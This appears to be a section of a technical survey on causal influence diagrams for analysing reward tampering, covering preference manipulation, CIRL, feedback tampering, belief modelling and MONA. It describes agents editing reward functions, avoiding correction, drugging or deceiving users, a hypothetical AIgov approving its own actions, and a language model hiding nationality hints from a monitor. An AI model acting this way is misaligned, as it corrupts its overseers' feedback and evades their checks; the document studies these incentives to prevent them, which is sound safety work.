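| What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| reward as judged at each moment | influence | leave alone |
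| reward as judged at the end | influence | push towards poetry until the last step |
| reward as judged at the start | leave alone | push towards poetry |
| reward as judged by the preferences he would have had without the system | leave alone | push towards poetry |
| reward as judged at each moment, without altering how his preferences develop | leave alone | leave alone |
| only improvements over inaction that all his possible selves accept | leave alone | leave alone |

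The last two objectives look best here, but they also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they tried either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

Judging by the preferences at the start is close to what an agent does when it scores the future with its current reward function. Derek's case shows a limit of the path test for such an agent. His later preferences have no arrow to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. It changes them anyway, as a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with inaction:

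$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This catches side effects, at the price of calling something an incentive that the agent may have no use for.

### Delicate parts of the state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's motive to manipulate *delicate* parts of the state, but accept side effects on them. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs are. The paper splits the state into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$, and trains the agent on a diagram without the arrows from actions and robust states into $Z_t$.

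To score an action $a$, the designer computes the utility that would follow if $a$ had its usual effects on $S$ while $Z$ took the values it would have had under some default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}, a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Fixing that later policy leaves a diagram with one decision, to which the path test applies. In the persuasion example, let the default be to say nothing. The user then goes on disliking rocks in the calculation, whatever the agent actually says. Persuasion gains nothing and takes time that the agent could spend fetching, so the agent leaves the user alone.

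The agent may still change people's beliefs by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken without a motive to affect it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives fumbling and rough use. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. Carroll and colleagues are less hopeful, noting that the simulated recommender system in the same paper does not appear stable.

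This method also needs quantities that, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments cannot determine for effects that take more than one time step. A designer therefore needs a causal model of how people's minds change, as with the reward function that would have resulted from a harmless policy. Because the method cuts every arrow into the delicate state, the agent gets no credit for truthfully telling the user that the stones are glass.

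### The human as a second player

A likelihood represents the user as a mechanism that turns preferences into answers. But people also choose what to say with the listener in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither goal has to be written into the reward.

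Everitt and colleagues drew this game as an influence diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Each step has a decision node $A^{\mathrm{H}}_t$ for the human and another for the robot. The human's preferences have information links to the human's decisions and arrows to the rewards. The robot sees what the human does, and both players maximise the same utility nodes.

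In this drawing, the human's actions also change the next state. That creates a path absent from direct learning with private feedback:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to A^{\mathrm{H}}_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The March 2021 tampering paper lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a form of direct learning. However, the paper's claim that the agent will only seek information holds only when feedback is private, so it does not apply to this diagram. The robot may want to steer the human, for example by leaving a diamond within easy reach so that the human carries it. With fixed preferences and a shared reward, this steering is mostly cooperation, but it need not be honest. If the human would ignore a long true explanation but act on a short false one, giving the false one may lead to a better outcome by both their standards.

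A small constructed example shows what teaching adds. The human likes either diamonds only or both diamonds and rocks, with equal probability, and demonstrates by picking up one stone. A *literal* human who likes both picks at random, while a *pedagogic* human who likes both picks the rock, because a diamond would leave the robot unsure. After seeing a diamond, a robot that expects a literal human assigns a probability of two-thirds to the human liking diamonds only, and a robot that expects a pedagogic human is certain of it. Both robots guess correctly every time if the human is pedagogic, but only three times in four if the human is literal, and the robot that expected a pedagogic human is certain of its wrong guesses too.

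*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game where the two players share the payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Designers therefore risk more by overestimating how much the human teaches than by underestimating it.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result from an older experiment, in which human-robot pairs did a cooking task and the robot had to work out the recipe. When the human acted rationally and taught as the cooperative game predicts, the pairs made the right dish 94 per cent of the time, averaged over four models the robot might have of the human. When the human made occasional mistakes and did not teach, the average fell to 41 per cent. Changing the robot's model mattered much less, as the averages for the four models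 ranged from 66 to 77 per cent.

### What happens to the single-agent criteria

With one agent, an analyst can turn every decision but one into a chance node and apply the path test to the decision that remains. The same step works for a human whose policy stays fixed, turning the human's decision back into a feedback distribution. It fails for a human who adapts to the robot's policy. In the example with the stones, the human moves first, so no path leads from the robot's action to the human's choice. Yet if the robot ignored demonstrations, a human who liked both stones would have no reason to pick the rock. The human's choice therefore depends on how the robot interprets it, but the graph has no arrow for this dependence.

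The rule about information does not cover other people's decisions, even when the human shares the reward, because a fallible human may misjudge which action serves it.

Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, gives a criterion for several agents with separate utilities. A manipulator $M$ has a manipulation incentive over a target $T$ if the diagram contains paths

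$$D^M \dashrightarrow D^T \to R^M \qquad \text{and} \qquad D^M \to R^T.$$

In words, $M$ can gain by controlling the target's decision and can also affect the target's reward. Ward's main concern is an AI system that manipulates another assistant's user, so that the assistant learns a reward function that suits the manipulator. For example, if two people have assistants that bargain for them, one person's assistant might convince the other person that speed matters more than price. The other person's assistant would then learn to concede on price.

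This is too broad a test for manipulation in the everyday sense, because a diagram of simple helpfulness has the same two kinds of path. The robot that leaves a diamond within the human's reach can gain from the human's decision and can affect the human's reward.

### What the evaluator believes the system did

The diagrams with a changing $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,t}$ combine beliefs and preferences in one node. It helps to separate them when modelling feedback, because someone can want the right thing and still reward the wrong behaviour. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it.

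Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit such feedback to the behaviour that the evaluator believed in. They assume that people judge behaviour by its *features*, such as whether the hand holds the ball. For a complete course of events $\xi$, an *ontology* $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the true strength of each feature. For an observation $o$, such as a video, a *feature belief function* $\epsilon(o)$ gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are present. The same weights $R_\Omega$ say how much the person values each feature in both cases:

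$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R_\Omega \rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R_\Omega \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the strengths, each multiplied by its weight. $G$ is the true value of what happened, and $G_{\mathcal{O}}$ is the value that the feedback expresses. The human belief model describes everything in the feedback process except the weights. Given this model, the designer can use the feedback to solve for the weights and then calculate what the person would think of behaviour they never saw properly.

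Take two features, "grasped" and "only in front". The evaluator sees the misleading video, believes the ball was grasped, and gives a score of 1. A standard method would conclude that being in front of the ball is worth 1. With the belief model, the equation is

$$1 \cdot R_{\text{grasped}} + 0 \cdot R_{\text{in front}} = 1,$$

so grasping is worth 1 and the value of being in front remains unknown. Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undetermined the *ambiguity*. A second video from the side, which the evaluator reads correctly and scores 0, settles the other weight. In general the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across all the observations, span every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré call such a model *complete*.

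With an accurate belief model, the agent gains nothing by fooling the evaluator, because the designer can tell that the praise is for a grasp that did not happen. This is direct learning with a good likelihood, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has a list of the features a person uses, let alone a function for what that person infers from a video. Lang and Forré show that a different model can be used instead if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. So far the work is theoretical, and it takes the evaluator's values as fixed.

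### Whether a belief node is redundant

One can object that none of this needs a new node, because the update distribution for the implemented reward function already depends on the state and the agent's action. If the agent talks the user into a different correction, the distribution can account for this, and the arrow $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ already in the diagram shows the incentive.

For a standard agent, the objection is largely right. Leaving out the node need not change any expected reward if the state records whatever lasts in the user's mind. Otherwise, a lasting belief that affects several corrections would need its own node, as the user's preferences do. The objection fails completely for direct learning, because that diagram has no implemented reward function and so no update distribution to absorb the user's beliefs. Without a node for changing preferences, the analyst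 would conclude that the agent can only seek information.

The usual reply is that an explicit node makes deception visible. Compare

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,2} \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2.$$

On the left, the agent edits the program that computes its reward, while on the right it changes the user's mind and lets the user edit the program. A password on the file might stop the first agent but would not stop the second, so a designer has good reason to draw the two routes separately.

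Carroll and colleagues answer a similar objection, that one could put $\theta_t$ into the state and use an ordinary Markov decision process. They prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen an objective, if the state also records the history. But the usual way of doing this implicitly judges each moment by the preferences held at that moment, and optimizing that objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Keeping $\theta$ separate makes it possible to still ask what Bob would have said beforehand.

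Still, the reply is slightly too strong. The path through $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,2}$ shows that the agent may gain by changing the user's mind, but a true report about glass stones changes it along the same arrows as a forged one. Identifying deception requires comparing what the person believes with what is true, and a single node for the user's mind doesn't allow that comparison. Lang and Forré have both quantities, $\epsilon(o)$ and $\lambda(\xi)$, so a false belief appears as a difference between them.

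## Splitting, merging and combining nodes

Each diagram so far shows one part of the reward process and leaves out most of the others. Both versions of Everitt and Hutter's paper have an appendix that combines several parts in one diagram and specifies how each variable gets its value.

### The combined diagrams of 2019 and 2021

The August 2019 appendix combines a trained reward function, a camera and a memory:

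| Variable | How it gets its value |
|---|---|
| intended reward function $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ | prior distribution $P(\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*)$ |
| state $S_{t+1}$ | $T(S_t, A_t)$ |
| observation $O_t$ | $O(S_t)$ |
| feedback $D_t$ | $P(\,\cdot \mid \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*, S_t)$ |
| reward parameter $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ | $RM(D_1, \dots, D_t)$ |
| reward $R_t$ | $R(O_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t)$ |
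| memory $I_t$ | $P(\,\cdot \mid I_{t-1}, S_t, O_t, R_t)$ |
| action $A_t$ | $\pi(I_t)$ |

An ordinary memory would record only observations and rewards. Everitt and Hutter explain that the memory depends on the state here only so that the diagram can represent tampering with the memory. The feedback has no arrow into the memory, so this agent learns about feedback only through the resulting rewards.

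This diagram shows fewer kinds of tampering than the paper discusses. It includes a path for feedback tampering, $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$. But the observation function $O$ is fixed, so a photograph in front of the lens affects the reward along the same path as a real diamond, $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. No action has an arrow into $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$, so the agent cannot edit the reward function directly.

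The March 2021 appendix makes different choices. It gives the observation function a node and bases rewards on belief states:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t), \qquad R^k_t = R(B^k_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_k),$$

where $B^k_t$ is again the belief state under the step-$k$ predictive model. Tampering with the camera now has a path of its own, but there is no feedback node. The user's wishes affect the implemented reward function directly.

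In that appendix, the distribution for the implemented reward function omits the state and the action, although the main text of the same version includes both. As printed, the equations give no action a path to $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$, so the path test would rule out reward function tampering. The omission is probably an oversight, but leaving out a single parent can change the result of the test.

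Neither appendix covers everything, so the next table collects the paths from all the diagrams discussed so far.

| Kind of tampering | Variable altered | Path | What has to be drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| editing the reward function | $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$ | a reward parameter for each step, with an arrow from the action |
| avoiding correction | $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_3$ | $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_3 \to R_3$ | an arrow from the state to the next reward parameter |
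| preserving the reward function | $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$ | separate time indices for the state and for the function that scores it |
| manipulating feedback | $D_2$ | $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$ | a feedback node that depends on the state |
| faking the reward input | $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | an observation function separate from the state |
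| altering memory | $I_2$ | $A_1 \to I_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ | a memory node that the action can affect |
| preserving the predictive model | $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2$ | $A^1_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2 \to A^2_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3$ | a predictive model for each step |
| changing the user's mind | $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,2}$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,2} \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$ | a preference node for each step |

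If both actions serve the same objective, the memory path only gives the agent a reason to become better informed. Neither version of the paper includes the last row, because both treat the user's wishes as fixed.

### What a merged node hides

An analyst who wants a simpler diagram can merge nodes. The August 2019 version writes the pair $(S_t, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t)$ as a single full state $\bar S_t$. With only the full state drawn, the first action reaches the second reward along

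$$A_1 \to \bar S_2 \to R_2.$$

This path is present whether the agent can push stones, flip the sign on the rocks, or do both. The path test flags both honest work and tampering, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Merging also loses results that the finer diagram could prove. Consider the agent that scores the future with its current reward function and plans as though that function will never change. In its planning diagram, no path leads from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ to any reward it is maximising, which proves that it has no incentive to tamper with $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$. Once $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ is merged with $S_2$, the combined node has a path to the reward because the stones do. The diagram then no longer rules out an incentive to tamper, although the agent is no more dangerous than before. The path test can only prove that an incentive is absent, and merging can remove such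 a proof. Merging cannot hide a possible incentive, because any path through one of the parts is also a path through the merged node.

Sometimes a merge creates a path that neither part had. Take a direct learning agent, whose rewards depend on what the user really wants, and suppose it gets its first feedback after its first action. The action can affect the feedback $D_2$, which reaches the rewards only through the agent's own next action. The preferences $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ reach every reward, but no action can affect them. An analyst who draws a single node $M$ for what the user says and wants gets

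$$A_1 \to M \to R_2,$$

which suggests that the agent might gain by changing what the user wants. Leaving a node out, as the shorter feedback diagram does with the reward parameter, is safer than merging it in this way, because every path between the remaining nodes survives.

### Where to split

Splitting reverses the process. The functions in the 2019 list are fixed on the assumption that nobody can alter the mechanisms they represent. If someone can alter one, the analyst gives its function a parameter and draws the parameter as a node, as the papers do for the reward function and the observation function. Everitt and Hutter suggested in 2019 that, with some work, an analyst could do the same for the likelihood that a direct learning agent uses to interpret feedback. The designer could then correct a bad likelihood and make the agent indifferent to the correction.

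Splitting a node always leaves another rule fixed. Even when the diagram includes $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ as a node, the functional $R$ stays fixed, and an agent might tamper with that too. The analyst has to stop splitting at some point, usually when the agent seems unable to change the rule that remains.

A split also requires a way to sort facts between the new nodes, which may not exist. In a hypothetical case from the 2019 version, a city gives control of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding to a system called AIgov, which learns what residents want from a web form. While testing improvements to the form, AIgov discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes, and it soon approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them.

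If $D_t$ stands for whatever arrives through the form, AIgov's submissions are feedback, and the path through $D_2$ covers them. If $D_t$ stands for what residents say, the submissions bypass $D_2$, and the diagram omits their influence unless it has another arrow into $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$. The database is the same in both cases. Another of the paper's robots learns from a button on its head that the user presses, and finds that it can press the button itself by banging its head against a wall. This raises the same question of whether the robot's own presses count as feedback.

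### A category that disappeared

Feedback tampering was a separate category in August 2019 and became part of reward function tampering in March 2021. The 2019 category already included both AIgov, which alters the record of what users said, and agents that alter the user's mind. Those agents give the user unlimited access to a drug that makes people approve of anything, plant stories in the user's news feed about how to train a reward model, or implant false memories of the agent's good deeds. They belong with AIgov in the 2019 diagram because all of these routes pass through $D_t$.

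All of them also change $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$, as does an agent that edits the reward program. Without a feedback node, the 2021 diagram can use one update distribution for all of these, and nobody has to classify AIgov's submissions. But it is less useful to a designer who wants to know whether to guard the web form or the program file. The 2021 version does, however, include a feedback node for direct learning, where there is no implemented reward function to merge it into.

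The choice of category can affect how people judge the same motive. In their 2019 section on reward functions, Everitt and Hutter count an agent's incentive to preserve its reward function as partly an advantage. In the section on feedback, they call it a tampering incentive and say that the advantage is gone. They describe a gridworld in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their answers. The agent runs from both. If the expert catches it, it no longer minds the expert and flees only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it flees only from the expert. The path is

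$$A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

A good reason for the harsher judgement is that a reward function still in training is supposed to change. But that reason concerns the state of the reward function, so it would apply equally to a half-finished function that a programmer corrects by hand.

### Cutting off later rewards

The diagrams in *MONA* avoid the problem of boundaries by drawing no parts of the reward process at all. They contain only states, actions, rewards and approvals. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, the objective for action $a_i$ is $r^I_i + r^A_i$, its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. They give the state that an action produces the same number as the action, so $a_i$ leads to $s_i$. Their Theorem 3.1 compares the variables on which $a_i$ has an instrumental control incentive:

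| Training method | Variables with an incentive |
|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and $r_i, \dots, r_T$ |
| MONA | $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ |

The proof applies the path test. Under ordinary training, the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$ leads to each later reward. Under MONA, the later rewards still exist but are not utility nodes for this action and have no utility nodes downstream, so the only remaining paths lead through the next state to the immediate reward and to the approval. For the listed incentives, the proof shows only that the graph allows them, although the theorem is worded as though they are always present. The other incentives are absent in every model with this graph.

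That absence matters for multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy with a high total reward for which at least two steps were jointly necessary and individually insufficient. Typically, an early step makes it possible for a later step to collect the reward. Under MONA, training gives the early step no credit for that later reward. This holds whether the early step blocks a camera, writes an easy test or edits a file, so the theorem doesn't require identifying the part that the agent tampered with.

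One of their experiments would be hard to place in the table of paths. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality there. In the synthetic data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and matched the sign of their cash flow 70 per cent of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, but it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for one nationality than for another. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored no higher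 than was possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

One could describe the hidden hint as tampering with the monitor's input or as gaming an unaltered monitor. The theorem gives the same result either way.

Within a single step, the theorem has the same weakness as any merged diagram. Because the state $s_i$ includes both the boxes and the camera, an action that immediately earned undeserved reward would use the same path as honest work. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address single-step hacking.

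Cutting off later rewards also removes the incentive for honest preparation. In Farquhar and colleagues' camera gridworld, the agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and −0.01 for every step. Moving a box closer to the hole therefore has an immediate reward of −0.01, the same as blocking the camera or doing nothing, so the agent has to rely on the approval to choose between these moves. If the approval is good enough, the agent loses little performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy when the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy.

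They also explain why the theorem, which removes the training incentive for a certain kind of plan, cannot guarantee that an agent never carries out a multi-step hack. An action that looks good immediately might set one up by accident. Total reward also doesn't rise steadily as an agent looks further ahead. In a small example they give, an agent that considers one step ends with a total of 91, while one that considers two ends with −91.

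### One distribution over reward functions

Armstrong and colleagues also do without nodes for feedback and preferences. They use a policy, an environment, the history $h$ of actions and observations, and one conditional distribution,

$$\rho(R \mid h),$$

which gives the probability that $R$ is the correct reward function after history $h$. The reward model that trusts the latest answer is simple to write in this form. If the latest answer in $h$ is "diamond", $\rho$ gives probability 1 to the function that rewards diamonds.

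Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, shows how to translate between this approach and Everitt and Hutter's. The translation splits each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which are evidence about the reward function. The pieces then match as follows:

| Everitt and Hutter | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| the rule that turns feedback into an estimate of the reward function | $\rho$ |
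| the environment together with $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ | the environment |

An expert who truthfully reports what the user wants can be modelled in two ways. Everitt and Hutter use one environment and a parameter, $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$, with two possible values, rocks or diamonds. The other formalism uses two possible environments, one in which the expert would answer "rock" and one in which the expert would answer "diamond", and the agent doesn't know which it is in. Since the agent never observes $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ directly, its situation is the same in both formalisms. As Armstrong puts it, the user's reward function is essentially part of the environment from the agent's point of view.

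The match is closest when the learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent only discovers facts that already hold. There is then a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment $\mu$, and

$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\, \eta(R \mid \mu).$$

The environment and $\eta$ together serve the same function as Everitt and Hutter's environment and $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$, but Armstrong adds that they don't correspond one to one. The environment in the learning formalism contains more information than Everitt and Hutter's, and $\eta$ contains less than $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$. In the example, the environment already determines what the expert would answer, so $\eta$ only specifies how to infer the user's wishes from that answer.

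The translation loses the route by which the agent influenced the reward function. Asking the fool, drugging the user and filling in the web form a thousand times are all represented only as policies that shift the average of $\rho$, so a designer can learn that the process is riggable without learning what to repair. Because $\rho$ is a fixed rule, the formalism also cannot represent an agent that overwrites the program that computes $\rho$. However, $\rho$ can distinguish an honest question from a leading one, which a path through $D_2$ cannot. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

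In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey suggested how to put these conditions back in causal terms. He guessed that uninfluenceability may be similar to the feedback having no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggability to the feedback having no effect on average. The example of the child with two undecided parents shows the difference, since asking the other parent may change the child's career without changing the odds. A graph alone could not check Carey's guess, because average effects depend on probabilities.

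### Joining diagrams

The combined diagrams of 2019 and 2021 were each drawn by hand. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) give a general rule for joining smaller diagrams. Their models can have open inputs, which are variables with neither a probability distribution nor an equation. Two models can be joined if every variable they share is an open input of one of them. Benthall and Lujan call the shared variables a bridge.

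Their examples come from economics. A consumer divides spending between two periods, and the savings at the end of the first are the only link to the second, so the bridge is one variable. If high spending in the first period makes the same spending less satisfying in the second, first-period spending affects later utility through both savings and habit, so the bridge has to contain both.

An agent that can change its reward function has the same structure. Its first action affects later rewards through both the stones and the reward parameter, so a diagram of the first step and a diagram of the rest must share both $S_2$ and $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$. A bridge with $S_2$ alone would describe an agent whose reward function nobody can alter. Benthall and Lujan mention reward tampering only as earlier work and do not apply their rule to it. But to write out the bridge, an analyst would have to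 list every variable through which one step can affect the next.

They also give a condition under which the second diagram can be solved first. The bridge must carry no further information about the later utilities once the later decisions and everything the agent observes before making them are known. The condition holds if the agent sees both the stones and the sign on the rocks before its second action, but fails if the sign is hidden, because the sign still affects the reward. If each half has 100 possible policies and the bridge has 8 possible values, solving the second half first takes about 900 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for an exhaustive search of the whole problem.

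The framework can also model memory as a choice. In one example, the agent decides how accurately to remember and incurs a larger penalty for greater accuracy, whereas the 2019 memory node carries no penalty. So far the framework covers only one agent with one objective. The 2021 version models an agent whose reward function changes during the episode as a series of agents. Representing such an agent in this framework would require extending it to several agents, which Benthall and Lujan leave to future work.

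### Routes nobody drew

The path test can check only the routes in the diagram, however the analyst combines the parts. A capable agent might find a route that nobody thought of, such as a bug in the operating system that runs the reward program. The analyst would then conclude from the diagram that the agent has no incentive to tamper when it does have one. This is a serious objection because the most worrying systems are those likely to find routes their designers missed.

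The usual reply is that a diagram at least makes its assumptions visible. Each missing arrow is a specific claim that a critic can dispute. For example, a diagram with no arrow from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ to $S_{t+1}$ assumes that the reward function is private, and a critic can point to the supervisor who reads the parameter and reacts to it. An informal argument that an agent "has no reason to care" about its reward function would rely on the same assumption without showing where.

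This reply works better for missing arrows than for missing variables. A reader can check every pair of nodes for a missing arrow, but no similar procedure finds a missing node. Everitt and Hutter (2019) discuss one such node. All their diagrams divide time into fixed, objective steps. An agent that could affect how the steps are counted might make them pass more quickly where rewards are high and more slowly where rewards are low. Because no node represents the length of a step, none of the diagrams contains a path for this kind of tampering. Everitt and Hutter noticed the omission by listing the assumptions of the whole framework, since the path test could not have revealed it.

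Coarse diagrams are less vulnerable to this problem. If a state node represents everything in the world at a given moment, it already includes any bug in the operating system. The MONA diagram has this advantage. Its crucial feature is that no arrows run from later states and rewards to the objective for the current action. Whether those arrows are really absent depends mostly on the training procedure, which the designer controls and can inspect, whereas the privacy of a reward function depends on everyone who might read it.

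Designers can restore even these arrows without noticing. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave a summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and based the summary's approval on the resulting decision. Training still optimised one step at a time, and the model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step. But the approval now depended on a consequence of the summary, which restored a path from the summary through a decision to the objective. The hacking returned because the model learned to hint at nationality in a way that the frozen copy picked up.
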